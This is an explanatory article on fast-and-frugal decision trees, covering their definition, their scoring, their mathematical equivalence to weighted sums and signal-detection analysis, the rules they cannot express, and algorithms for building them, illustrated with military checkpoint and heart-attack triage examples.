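# Fast-and-Frugal Trees: Simple Decision Trees as Transparent Models of Choice and Behaviour

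## What a fast-and-frugal tree is and how to read one

A fast-and-frugal tree is a decision tree for choosing between two options. It asks a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads immediately to a decision. The form comes from psychological research on how people decide when time and information are limited. Such trees now exist for emergency medicine, for military checkpoints and for judging whether a bank is likely to fail. Psychologists also use them to describe how people, including magistrates, make decisions.

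Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, built a fast-and-frugal tree for soldiers who see a vehicle coming towards them and must judge whether it carries civilians or a suicide attacker. The soldier first asks whether there is more than one person in the vehicle. If there is, the vehicle counts as not hostile and the soldier asks nothing more. If the driver is alone, the soldier asks whether the vehicle slows down or stops when signalled. If it does neither, it counts as hostile. If it does either, the soldier asks whether there is any further sign of a threat, and the vehicle counts as hostile only if there is.

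For example, a family car with four people in it approaches fast and ignores the signal to slow down. The first question, about the number of occupants, classifies it as not hostile, so its speed doesn't matter. A pickup with only a driver also fails to slow down, and the second question classifies it as hostile. A white saloon with only a driver slows down as told, but it matches a description circulated by intelligence officers, so the third question classifies it as hostile. Without the intelligence warning, the saloon would have been classified as not hostile.

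The first question is about the number of occupants. The experts whom Keller and Katsikopoulos interviewed agreed that several occupants point strongly to civilians, because a suicide attacker is valuable to the insurgents and a second one in the same car would be a waste. Plenty of civilians also drive alone, so a lone driver only leads to the next question. The last question is meant to catch an attacker who obeys the signal in order to get close. But the tree would classify two attackers in one car as civilians at the first question, whatever else the soldier noticed. Keller and Katsikopoulos raise this case and reply that one can adapt the tree to new data, though that would hardly help against the first such attack.

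### Definition

Each piece of information used in the tree is a cue (a feature or attribute in machine learning), and an answer that leads directly to a decision is an exit. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, give the usual definition, in which a tree with *m* cues has *m* + 1 exits, one at each cue except the last, which has two. The checkpoint tree has three cues, so it has four exits. Its exit structure, the sequence of decisions at its exits, is "not hostile", "hostile", and then one of each at the last cue. Wang and colleagues also divide the procedure into three rules that a programmer could code directly. A search rule sets the order of the cues, a stopping rule ends the search at the first exit reached, and a decision rule gives the decision for that exit.

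This definition doesn't limit the tree's length. A list of forty questions could satisfy it, but nobody would remember them all. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the tree has only a few cues (three is a common default) and the user checks each one once and separately. A single cue can still cover several signs. For example, "any further sign of a threat" can cover an intelligence report, a visible weapon or a car lying low to the ground, but it counts as one cue only because the soldier answers with a single yes or no.

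In an ordinary decision tree, the two answers to a question can each lead to different further questions, so the tree can double in width at every level. Keller and colleagues drew the complete version of the checkpoint tree, which has eight end points, one for each combination of three yes-or-no answers. The soldier has to go through all three questions every time, but the verdict is the same as the fast-and-frugal tree's in all eight cases. Trees that algorithms build from data need not be complete, but without restrictions they can still have dozens of questions.

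A weighted sum differs even more from a fast-and-frugal tree. In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) compare the two for a 65-year-old woman who may have heart disease. Their formula is a logistic regression, which multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It requires her sex, her type of chest pain, her blood pressure and the number of major vessels visible on X-ray. The resulting probability is 70.7 per cent, above the threshold of 50 per cent, so she is classified as high risk. With their fast-and-frugal tree, the doctor first checks a scan of blood flow to the heart, which is normal, and then the type of chest pain, which is atypical angina. That second answer leads to an exit that classifies her as low risk.

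So the two methods disagree about her. The example illustrates the procedure and is no evidence about which method is more accurate, but one can see where they part. The X-ray result pushes her score up in the formula. In the tree it is the third cue, and the doctor never gets that far. Decision researchers call the formula compensatory, because a strong value on one cue can make up for a weak value on another. The tree is non-compensatory: later cues, however many, cannot overturn an earlier exit. (A weighted sum with suitably steep weights can still reproduce the verdicts of any fast-and-frugal tree, though by a different route.)

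### Where the idea comes from

Herbert Simon argued from the 1950s that real decision makers lack the time, knowledge and computing power to find the best option, so they use approximate methods, which work well when they suit the environment. He called this bounded rationality. Many economists took the phrase to mean optimising while accounting for the resources spent on searching. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) reject this reading in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, because working out the ideal moment to stop searching can take more knowledge and calculation than solving the original problem. Gerd Gigerenzer's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development instead set out to write simple rules precisely enough for a computer to run, and then to test when they succeed.

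Their best-known rule is take-the-best, which is used to judge which of two things is larger, such as which of two German cities has more people. The user checks the cues in order of how often each has pointed to the right answer, stops at the first one that differs between the cities, and chooses the city it favours. A fast-and-frugal tree applies the same principle to sorting a single case into one of two classes.

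Todd and Gigerenzer open with a tree that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues had designed for heart attack patients. Patients with systolic blood pressure under 91 are high risk. Of the others, those under 62.5 years old are low risk, and the rest are high risk only if their heartbeat is abnormally fast. Every question has an exit, so this is a fast-and-frugal tree, although it was not called one. Todd and Gigerenzer add that such a tree can take heavy computation to construct even when it takes little to use, and their own programme looked for rules that are also easy to construct. Emergency services had arrived at similar trees through practice. In a 1980s triage scheme for mass casualties, the first question is whether the victim can walk, and anyone who can needs no urgent help.

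The name is more recent. *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) credits Laura Martignon, Oliver Vitouch, Masanori Takezawa and Malcolm Forster with introducing and defining fast-and-frugal trees in 2003. It also credits similar models that Mandeep Dhami and others published in 2001 and 2002.

### Scoring a tree

Green and Mehr published another medical tree in 1997 to help doctors in a Michigan hospital decide which patients with a suspected heart attack should go to the coronary care unit and which to an ordinary bed. Woike and colleagues follow 89 patients through it. The first cue is a raised ST segment, a pattern in the electrocardiogram. It was present in 33 patients, who count as high risk at once. Among the other 56, chest pain was not the main complaint for 29, who count as low risk. The last cue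 is whether the remaining 27 had at least one other typical symptom. The tree classifies the 17 who did as high risk and the 10 who did not as low risk.

Fifteen of the 89 had a heart attack, 13 in the first group of 33 and two in the group of 17. Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022), in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, use the same patients to teach how to score trees. The counts are as follows.

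| Verdict of the tree | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 15 hits | 35 false alarms |
| Low risk | 0 misses | 39 correct rejections |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the tree classifies as positive, here 15 out of 15, or 100 per cent. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it classifies as negative, here 39 out of 74, or 53 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, about 76 per cent.

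Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here. The tree classifies 54 of 89 patients correctly (61 per cent). Sending every patient to an ordinary bed would be correct for 74 of them (83 per cent) but would miss every heart attack. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. The difference between overall and balanced accuracy matters a great deal when one class is rare, as heart attacks are here and suicide attackers are at a checkpoint.

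The tree's sensitivity was perfect, but it could well be lower for new patients because, as Woike and colleagues point out, the same 89 patients were used both to build the tree and to test it. The small number of heart attacks, only 15, makes this more likely. Adding questions can make the problem worse. Twenty of the 35 false alarms had a raised ST segment. A further question might send some of them to an ordinary bed, and Martignon, Erickson and Viale tried chest pain. Ten patients had a raised ST segment without chest pain, but three of them had heart attacks. Splitting this group once more isolates two patients who had no other symptom either, and neither had a heart attack. A complete tree would send the next such patient to an ordinary bed on the evidence of those two cases. Overfitting arises in this way, when a model picks up accidents of the data used to build it and is therefore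 less accurate on new cases.

Besides accuracy, a tree can be judged on frugality, or how little information the user needs. The common measure is the mean number of cues looked up per case, so a lower figure means a more frugal tree. In the hospital data, 33 patients needed one cue, 29 needed two and 27 needed three, which gives a mean of 1.9. Keller and Katsikopoulos calculate a mean of 1.2 for the checkpoint tree, because 84 per cent of the vehicles in their Afghan incident reports had several occupants and were classified at the first question. The mean would be higher on roads where most people drive alone. Phillips and colleagues call this mean "speed" and use "frugality" for the percentage of available cues that a method ignores, so a tree can look very frugal on their measure simply because the data set contains many unneeded cues.

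### Three uses, three right answers

Counting hits and misses requires a right answer to compare the tree's verdict with. For a tree that predicts, the right answer is a fact about the world, such as whether a patient in the hospital table had a heart attack. The data needed for this comparison can be missing. Of the 1,053 non-hostile vehicles in the Afghan reports, the checkpoint tree would have classified 78 as hostile, a specificity of 93 per cent. Its sensitivity is unknown because the reports on the seven successful attacks record the number of occupants but none of the other cues.

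When a tree advises a person, the right answer is the good decision, which depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In an airport example from Phillips and colleagues, staff hold every suspicious bag for half an hour of manual screening. A false alarm causes only that delay, while a miss may lead to deaths, so a tree that stops far too many harmless bags can still be the better one to use. They express this as weighted accuracy, *w* × sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × specificity, where *w* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the relative importance of avoiding misses. At *w* = 0.5 it equals balanced accuracy. The 35 false alarms in the hospital were wrong predictions, but sending those patients to the coronary care unit may still have been sound practice if the unit had spare beds.

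A tree used to give advice must also be transparent to the people who act on it. Keller and colleagues call one model more transparent than another for a given group of users if those users can understand, memorise, apply and teach it better. A tree could predict very well and still lack transparency in this sense. They tested the transparency of the checkpoint tree in a laboratory experiment.

The third use is to describe how an agent decides. Dhami's 2003 tree represents how London magistrates decide whether to grant bail, and a 2017 tree by Tan and colleagues represents how people decide whether to forgive someone who has hurt them. These trees are judged by fidelity, the share of cases in which the model gives the same decision as the agent, whether or not that decision was wise. Such a model usually describes decisions made in a particular role, meaning a position in a task with its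 own information, available actions and duties. The same person may follow a quite different rule outside that role.

The checkpoint example shows how much a description of what people do can differ from advice on what they should do. When Keller and Katsikopoulos analysed soldiers' behaviour, they found one cue that mattered throughout, whether the vehicle complied with signals. When a vehicle did not comply, soldiers moved to a higher level of force in 1,020 of 1,053 incidents, repeated the same level in 29 and broke off in 4. They always stopped escalating once a vehicle complied. A model with the single question "does it comply?" therefore has a fidelity of about 97 per cent for the decision to escalate, or more than 99 per cent if repeating the same level counts as escalating. Both figures probably overstate the model's fidelity, because soldiers wrote a report only after they had at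 least shown a weapon or used a similar warning, so the data omit vehicles they let through without one.

The three-question tree would describe the same soldiers badly. It clears all 890 vehicles with several occupants, but the soldiers had used some force or threat against every one of them. If any escalation counts as treating a vehicle as hostile, which is a crude measure, the tree and the soldiers agree in 78 of 1,053 cases, or 7 per cent. This low agreement is not a fault, because the tree is meant to change what soldiers do. The one-question model describes the soldiers accurately but would be a poor guide for them, since it would repeat their false alarms.

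A tree with high fidelity to an agent's decisions does not necessarily show how the agent reached them. Wang and colleagues distinguish process models, which are meant to reproduce the steps of a decision, from as-if models, which are meant to reproduce only its outcome. Phillips and colleagues do not claim that the trees their software builds reproduce the steps, even when the data are a doctor's diagnoses. This caution is reasonable because a person who weighs all the cues and a person who stops at the first exit can give identical answers in every case. To tell them apart, a researcher has to observe which cues each person looks up, in what order, and when they stop.

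## What the form can express: the mathematical results

A person who weighs all the cues can give the same answers as one who stops at the first exit, and simple arithmetic with three cues shows how. Suppose each cue is 1 if it points towards the class one is looking for and 0 if it doesn't. Signal-detection theory, which deals with telling two kinds of event apart, calls this class "signal" and the other "noise". At the checkpoint, the signal is a hostile vehicle. The first cue is 1 if the driver is alone, the second is 1 if the vehicle fails to slow down or stop, and the third is 1 if there is any further sign of a threat.

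### A tree as a weighted sum

A weighted sum can give the same verdicts on the three vehicles as the checkpoint tree. The cues get weights of 4, 2 and 1, and a vehicle is called hostile if the weights of the cues that equal 1 add up to at least 5. The family car with four people in it can't score more than 3, even if it ignores the signal and someone sees a weapon. The pickup scores at least 6, because its driver is alone and doesn't slow down. The white saloon scores 4 for its lone driver and 1 for the intelligence warning, for a total of 5. Without the warning it would score 4 and pass.

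The agreement holds for every vehicle. Each of the eight combinations of answers has a different score, from 0 to 7, and only 5, 6 and 7 reach the threshold. Those three scores belong to lone drivers who ignore the signal, show a further sign of a threat, or both. Other thresholds on the same score give the other three exit structures.

| Exits at the first two cues | Threshold | A case counts as signal if |
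|---|---|---|
| signal, signal | 1 | at least one cue equals 1 |
| signal, noise | 3 | the first cue equals 1, or both of the others do |
| noise, signal | 5 | the first cue equals 1, and so does at least one other |
| noise, noise | 7 | all three cues equal 1 |

The hospital tree for suspected heart attacks is in the second row and the checkpoint tree is in the third.

A fast-and-frugal tree can make the same decisions as a linear rule with cue weights of 4, 2 and 1 because each weight is greater than the sum of those after it. If the threshold is below 4, a case with the first cue reaches it regardless of the other cues, so the first cue has a signal exit. If the threshold is above 4, a case without the first cue can't reach it even with both of the others, so the first cue has a noise exit. The same reasoning applies to the remaining cases, using the cues weighted 2 and 1. Their threshold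 is reduced by 4 if they have the first cue and otherwise stays the same. For cases still undecided after the second cue, the decision depends on whether the last cue adds its one point.

The same steps work for any number of cues if each weight is double the next. A tree's threshold is 1 plus the sum of the weights of the cues with noise exits. The checkpoint tree has a noise exit only at the first cue, so its threshold is 1 + 4 = 5. Thresholds of 2, 4 and 6 give shorter fast-and-frugal trees. With a threshold of 4, for example, only the first cue matters.

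Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike (2008), in *Categorization with limited resources*, give the general result that fast-and-frugal trees are equivalent to weighted sums with a threshold and non-compensatory weights, meaning that each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights. Weights that double meet this condition, but so do others, such as 10, 3 and 1, with thresholds of 1, 4, 11 and 14.

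A tree can't be more accurate than the best weighted sum of the same yes-or-no cues, because the tree is itself one of those sums. Any advantage trees have must come from something else. They may need fewer cues per case, be easier for people to use, or overfit less when someone has to estimate the weights from a few examples.

### Exit structure and the balance of errors

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 adds cases to those called signal and removes none. The tree can then only gain hits, but it can also only gain false alarms. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, used this property to connect the trees with signal-detection theory, which describes a decision maker by two numbers. If *H* is the share of signals called signal, *F* is the share of noise called signal, and *z* converts a share into a score on the standard normal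 curve, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The first number, *d′*, measures how well the decision maker tells the two classes apart. The second, *c*, measures the decision maker's bias toward one class or the other. A negative *c* means the decision maker is liberal, or inclined to call things signal, and a positive *c* means they are conservative.

Luan and colleagues proved that one can compare the leanings of two trees without any data if both use the same cues in the same order. The tree with the signal exit at the first point where their exits differ is at least as liberal as the other, whatever comes afterwards. They call this lexicographic decision bias because the order of two words in a dictionary also depends on the first letter that differs.

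Both trees decide the same cases in the same way until they reach the cue where they differ. There, the first tree classifies every remaining case that has the cue as a signal. The second tree dismisses every remaining case that lacks the cue, so any case it later classifies as a signal must have the cue, and the first tree has already classified that case as a signal. This proof requires no assumptions about how common the cues are or how they are related.

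In longer trees, one tree can be more liberal than another even with fewer signal exits. Luan and colleagues compare two trees with five cues. One has a signal exit followed by three noise exits, and the other has a noise exit followed by three signal exits. The first is more liberal, but only slightly. With cue weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, their thresholds are 15 and 17. The trees disagree on two of the 32 combinations of answers, when only the first cue is positive and when every cue except the first is positive.

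Which leaning is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Among the 89 hospital patients, the original tree sent all 15 who had heart attacks to the coronary care unit, along with 35 others. A second tree keeps the order of the cues but reverses the first two exits. A patient without a raised ST segment goes straight to an ordinary bed. A patient with a raised ST segment goes to the unit if chest pain is the main complaint, and otherwise only if there is another typical symptom. This tree sends 31 patients to the unit, 13 with heart attacks and 18 without, so it misses two heart attacks but raises 17 fewer false alarms than the original.

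The reversed tree has a higher balanced accuracy than the original, 81 per cent against 76 per cent, but which tree is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *M* be the loss from a miss compared with a hit, and *F* the loss from a false alarm compared with a correct rejection (*F* no longer stands for a share). The total loss from errors is 35*F* for the original tree and 2*M* + 18*F* for the reversed tree. The original has the smaller loss if 2*M* is more than 17*F*, that is, if a miss is more than 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Many doctors would probably put the ratio for a missed heart attack higher than that. The figure of 8.5 is fragile because it rests on the two patients the reversed tree misses, and with three misses it would fall below 6.

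Luan and colleagues argue that the same hospital tree's liberal leaning suits the task, since most people would think a miss worse than a false alarm. That is true, but when signals are rare, a liberal tree is justified only if a miss is sufficiently worse. In one of their payoff schemes, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 50. Compared with a correct decision, a miss therefore loses 60 points and a false alarm 20. Their calculations assume that signal and noise are equally common, and under this scheme they favour the most liberal of the four trees. Only 17 per cent of the hospital's patients had heart attacks, and for them the same scheme favours the reversed tree, whose errors lose 480 points relative to correct decisions, against 700 for the original.

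A tree can also be too liberal. The original tree already catches every heart attack in the data, so a tree with two signal exits could only add false alarms, and it would add many. The *d′* values that Luan and colleagues report imply that it would produce 64 false alarms among the 74 patients without a heart attack. Its *d′* is 0.73, compared with 1.90 for the original tree.

A drop that large is unusual in their calculations. They computed the four trees' performance for 6,006 combinations of cue quality and correlation, assuming normally distributed cue values, and found that changing the exits usually altered a tree's leaning a great deal and *d′* only a little. With real cues, *d′* can change more. In the hospital, nearly every patient had at least one of the three signs, so "at least one" was a poor rule.

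Changing a tree's exit structure shifts its leaning towards one decision or the other in steps, whereas a weighted sum's threshold can be set anywhere. Three cues allow four exit structures, and five allow 16. In one comparison, Luan and colleagues added two weaker cues to three good ones. This hardly changed *d′*, but it gave the designer 16 exit structures to choose from instead of four. A designer can also shift the leaning by moving a cue's cut-off, such as the age at which a patient counts as old.

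### Rules that no tree can express

A fast-and-frugal tree cannot express the rule "admit patients who have at least two of three symptoms". The tree must have an exit at its first question, but whichever symptom it asks about first, neither answer is enough to decide. A patient who has that symptom still needs one more, and a patient who lacks it may have both of the others. A weighted sum can express the rule with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. These weights are compensatory, because the second and third symptoms together outweigh the first.

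The "two out of three" rule differs from the hospital tree only in sending patients whose sole sign is a raised ST segment to an ordinary bed. It catches all 15 heart attacks with 33 false alarms, two fewer than the tree. Two patients are far too few to show that the rule is better, but they do show that the form can exclude a rule that fits the data slightly more closely.

Excluding the "two out of three" rule did not lower performance on average. In the 6,006 combinations that Luan and colleagues studied, the trees had a mean *d′* of 1.94 and the majority rule had 1.92. The trees also needed fewer cues per case, 1.75 against 2.36, even though the user of the majority rule could stop as soon as two cues agreed. An ideal observer who combined the exact values of all three cues reached a mean *d′* of 2.37. These figures assume perfect knowledge of the cues' properties. When the models had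 to learn those properties from small samples, the ideal observer lost its advantage.

A fast-and-frugal tree also can't express "exactly one of two". A staircase lamp with a switch on each floor follows this rule if it is lit only when one switch is up and the other is down. The position of one switch doesn't determine whether the lamp is lit, so the first question can't have an exit. A weighted sum can't express the rule either. The sum is zero when both switches are down, and the lamp must then be off, so the threshold must be above zero. Each switch's weight must reach that threshold alone, so the two weights together also reach it, and the lamp would be lit when both switches are up.

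A third kind of failure appears with four cues. Suppose an alarm should go off if A and B are both present, or if C and D are. No single answer about one cue settles this either, and again no weighted sum can do it. A + B and C + D would each have to reach the threshold, so the four weights would total at least twice the threshold. But A + C and B + D would each have to stay below it, so the same weights would total less than twice the threshold.

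Eiter, Ibaraki and Makino (1998) proved in *Decision Lists and Related Boolean Functions* which rules the form can express. In terms of trees, a fast-and-frugal tree can express a rule exactly when two conditions hold. A weighted sum with a threshold must be able to reproduce the rule, and so must a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" that uses each cue only once. "Two out of three" meets only the first condition, because any such formula for it has to repeat a cue. The alarm with two pairs meets only the second, and the staircase lamp meets neither.

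Eiter and colleagues were writing about decision lists, which computer scientists had studied since Rivest introduced them in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987). A decision list is a series of rules of the form "if this condition holds, give this verdict; otherwise go on", with a default verdict at the end. If each condition concerns a single cue, the list is a fast-and-frugal tree in another notation. Every rule is an exit, and the default is the second exit of the last cue. Rivest wanted to know which kinds of rule a computer can learn efficiently from examples, and arrived at the form without reference to psychology.

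Rivest also allowed conditions that join several cues with "and". Two cues per condition are enough for all three of the rules above. For "exactly one of two", the list is: if both switches are up, the lamp is off; otherwise, if the first is up, it is on; otherwise, if the second is up, it is on; otherwise it is off. More generally, Rivest proved that lists with up to *k* cues per condition can express every decision tree that asks at most *k* questions in a row, and many other rules. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, later found a false claim in one of Rivest's proofs, which compares decision lists with two standard families of logical formula. They gave a counterexample and proved a stronger theorem, so Rivest's conclusion still holds.

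The extra power makes the lists harder to use and gives a designer more conditions to choose from. Three cues allow six conditions that use one cue (present or absent) and another 12 that use two. Designers of fast-and-frugal trees already have a little of this freedom, because one cue can cover several signs. For example, a designer could make "at least two of these three symptoms" a single question. The mathematical limits apply only once the cues are fixed, but a designer who puts too much into one question loses some of the simplicity that was the reason for using a tree.

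### Different trees, same decisions

Luan and colleagues note that *m* cues allow *m*! orders and 2^(*m*−1) exit structures. Three cues give 6 × 4 = 24 trees, if the answer that points to signal is fixed in advance for each cue. But many of these trees make the same decisions, because swapping two neighbouring cues with the same kind of exit doesn't change the decision in any case. The last cue has both kinds of exit, so one can always swap it with the cue before it.

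The six trees with two signal exits all express the same rule, which is to decide "signal" if at least one cue is positive. The six with two noise exits also share one rule, which is to decide "signal" only if all three cues are positive. When the exits are signal and then noise, only the choice of first cue affects the rule, so the six trees express three rules. The same is true for noise and then signal. That gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 different rules.

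The same counting works for other numbers of cues. For comparison, the last column of this table gives the number of consistent rules that use every cue. A rule is consistent if an additional cue pointing to signal never changes its verdict from signal to noise.

| Cues | Trees | Different rules among them | All consistent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 192 | 46 | 114 |
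| 5 | 1,920 | 332 | 6,894 |

With three cues, trees can express every consistent rule except "two out of three". With five cues, they can express only about one in twenty, so the near-complete coverage at three cues doesn't extend to longer trees. Trees may still do well on more than one problem in twenty, because most of the rules they can't express may rarely be useful, and a tree can come close to a rule it can't match exactly.

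The table also shows that different trees can make the same decisions, so a record of decisions may not reveal the order in which the cues were checked. Luan and colleagues state that if all the exits from some cue onwards are of one kind, reordering the cues from there to the end doesn't change *d′*. It doesn't change any individual decision either. In the triage scheme for mass casualties, a victim who can't walk needs immediate treatment if any one of four further checks goes badly (breathing, breathing rate, circulation and response to simple commands). A paramedic could do those checks in any of 24 orders and sort every victim the same way.

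The checkpoint tree has this property in its last two questions. Suppose one soldier follows the tree as written. A second soldier, after finding a lone driver, asks about the further signs first, calls the vehicle hostile if there are any, and otherwise checks whether it slows down. Both treat a lone driver as hostile if either warning sign is present, so they would agree on every vehicle, and a model of one would have perfect fidelity to the other.

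Decisions do give some evidence of the order in which the questions are asked. The question about occupants has to come first in this tree, because a soldier who began with the signal and had a hostile exit there would stop the family car. But this difference shows only when a car with several occupants fails to slow down. If every such car slowed down when signalled, the soldier who began with the signal could then ask about the occupants and further signs, and would make the same decisions as the first soldier.

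Vargas, Martignon and Stenning (2023), in *Bounded rationality*, translate trees into logic programs, which are sets of if-then statements, with one statement for each exit. They prove that a tree is fast-and-frugal exactly when, for every statement with more than one condition, there is another that uses all but one of the same cues. For the checkpoint, one statement uses only the number of occupants, the next adds the response to the signal, and the last two add the further signs. A reader can recover the order in which the first soldier checks the cues from these statements but not from the verdicts alone, because the second soldier's program gives the same verdicts with different statements.

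The difference also affects what each soldier has to look up, so it matters for claims about how people think. For the white saloon that slows down but matches the intelligence warning, the first soldier needs three answers and the second needs two. For a pickup with a lone driver that ignores the signal and shows no other sign of a threat, the first soldier needs two and the second needs three.

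## How a tree is built from data or from interviews

Building a fast-and-frugal tree means choosing the cues, a cut-off for each numeric cue such as age, the order of the questions and the exits. For a short tree, a computer could try every combination. *Overview* (Phillips and Neth, 2025) introduces the FFTrees software with heart disease data that have 13 cues. There are 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 ways to choose and order four of them, and each has eight exit structures, which makes 137,280 trees even with fixed cut-offs. Another medical data set has only 68 patients but about 280 cues, which allow nearly 50 billion trees of four questions, so many of those trees would fit the patients by chance.

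The search also gets harder as rules get longer. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that finding the best cue order is NP-complete for rules like take-the-best, so no efficient method always finds it unless P = NP. Their proof covers rules that compare objects, not rules that classify them, but people who build trees also take shortcuts in the search.

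### Max and Zig-Zag

Martignon and colleagues proposed two methods, Max and Zig-Zag, that need only pencil and paper. Both use each cue's positive validity, the share of actual positives among cases that have the cue, and its negative validity, the share of actual negatives among cases that lack it. Max has four steps.

1. Cut each numeric cue at its median, so that about half the cases count as having it.
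2. Calculate both validities of each cue from all the cases.
3. Rank the cues by the higher of their two validities, breaking ties at random.
4. Ask about the cues in that order. If a cue's positive validity is higher, its presence leads to a positive exit. If its negative validity is higher, its absence leads to a negative exit. The last cue has both exits.

Suppose there are 100 invented cases, 40 of them positive, with three yes-or-no cues.

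| Cue | Positive validity | Negative validity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 28 (86%) | 56 of 72 (78%) |
| B | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| C | 28 of 50 (56%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |

The best figures are 90 per cent for B, 86 for A and 76 for C, so the order is B, A, C. The absence of B leads to a negative exit and the presence of A to a positive one. The 100 cases then leave the tree as follows.

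| Answers | Decision | Actual positives | Actual negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| B absent | negative | 4 | 36 |
| B present, A present | positive | 22 | 3 |
| B present, A absent, C present | positive | 9 | 8 |
| B present, A absent, C absent | negative | 5 | 13 |

The tree correctly classifies 22 + 9 = 31 of the 40 positives, a sensitivity of 0.775, and 36 + 13 = 49 of the 60 negatives, a specificity of 0.817. Forty cases need one cue, 25 need two and 35 need three, so the mean is (40 + 50 + 105) / 100 = 1.95 cues per case.

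Zig-Zag fixes the directions of the exits before it assigns the cues. Positive and negative exits alternate. Each positive exit gets the unused cue with the highest positive validity, and each negative exit gets the unused cue with the highest negative validity. Versions of the method differ in how they choose the first direction. Phillips and colleagues use the direction of the best-ranked cue, which here is B, so the first exit is negative. The next exit must be positive, so it gets A, and C comes last. Max produces the same tree. The two trees would have differed if A's absence had been more reliable than its presence, because Max would then have put two negative exits in a row.

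Max has a weakness when positives are rare. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* gives the example of a disease that 10 people in 1,000 have, and a test that detects 8 of them but also gives a positive result for 99 healthy people. Only 8 of the 107 positive results are correct (7 per cent), compared with 891 of the 893 negative ones (99.8 per cent). Max would therefore give this fairly good test a negative exit, as it would most cues for a rare disease.

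The 89 hospital patients show how much harm this can do. Of the 56 patients without a raised ST segment, 54 had no heart attack, while only 13 of the 33 with a raised ST segment had one. The other two cues are also more reliable when absent. A tree built by Max would therefore send patients to the coronary care unit only if they had all three signs, and would miss at least five of the 15 heart attacks. Zig-Zag does much better if it begins with a positive exit. It then puts the ST segment first and makes the same decisions as Green and Mehr's tree, whichever of the other two cues comes second.

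Neither method lets the builder say that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Neither limits the number of questions, so with 280 cues, either would produce a tree 280 questions long.

### The ifan and dfan algorithms

Phillips and colleagues wrote FFTrees, a free package for the statistical language R, partly to remove these two limitations. Its standard algorithm, ifan, builds a "fan" of trees that use the same cues but have different exits.

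1. For each numeric cue, try 20 evenly spaced cut-offs between the lowest and highest values, in both directions. Keep the one that gives the best balanced accuracy when the cue is used alone.
2. Rank the cues by that balanced accuracy and keep the best four.
3. Build a tree for each of the eight exit structures, without changing the order of the cues.
4. Remove questions at the bottom of a tree that fewer than 10 per cent of the cases reach, and give the last remaining question two exits.
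5. Choose the tree with the highest weighted accuracy.

In the 100 invented cases, A alone has a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, B 75 and C 67, so ifan puts A first. With sensitivity and specificity weighted equally, the best of its trees has a positive exit if A is present, then a negative exit if B is absent, and uses C to classify the remaining cases. It correctly classifies 33 of the 40 positives and 48 of the 60 negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent against 80 for Max's tree. The two trees disagree about only three cases, which have A but lack B. Two of these are positive and one is negative. This difference shows that Max can miss a tree that fits slightly better, but not which tree would do better on new data.

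Splitting a numeric cue at its median always divides the cases roughly in half, so it can't isolate a small high-risk group, such as the heart attack patients with blood pressure under 91 in Breiman's tree. Searching for the best cut-off can isolate such a group, but it is also more likely to fit a chance pattern in the data. Evenly spaced cut-offs also work badly when the data contain extreme values. If one person in a data set earns 10 million dollars a year and everyone else earns less than 100,000, the cut-offs are more than 500,000 dollars apart, and hardly any of them is useful.

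For cues with named values, such as types of chest pain, ifan first tests each value alone. It then combines values that point to the same outcome, starting with the best, and stops when adding another would lower the balanced accuracy. In the heart disease data, the resulting question seems backwards because patients with any type of chest pain, including typical angina, exit as low risk, while those without symptoms go on to the next question. This may be right for these patients, who were perhaps examined because something else seemed wrong, but a doctor should find out why before using the tree elsewhere.

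The same example produced seven trees instead of the expected eight, probably because of pruning. When two trees differ only at the third exit, removing the fourth question makes them identical, because the third question then has both exits.

### Treating each cue separately

Max, Zig-Zag and ifan all evaluate each cue on the whole data set, ignoring the other cues. This makes the estimates steadier. In the invented data, the negative validity of C is estimated from all 50 cases without C. Only 18 of these reach the question about C in Max's tree, and if the estimate used only those, a single case could change it by more than five percentage points. Ignoring the other cues loses little here, because the absence of C gives the right prediction in 76 per cent of the 50 cases and 72 per cent of the 18.

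At the other extreme, one could remember the outcomes for every combination of answers. Woike and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 women who have had a mammogram and an ultrasound scan. To judge a woman with a positive mammogram and a negative scan, a doctor looks up the 916 women with the same results and finds that four had breast cancer. This works well with two tests, but ten yes-or-no cues have 1,024 combinations, so 100 cases would leave at least 924 combinations with no cases.

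Treating cues separately works badly when the meaning of one cue depends on another. Phillips and colleagues give the example of weight, which might be related to heart disease differently in men and women, so that a single cut-off would suit neither sex. Their dfan algorithm, meant for such cases, starts from the eight exit structures and fills in each one separately. After placing the best cue at the first question, it removes the cases that exit there, then recalculates every cut-off and ranking from the remaining cases before choosing the next cue. A cue that is poor overall can therefore come second if it works well for those remaining cases.

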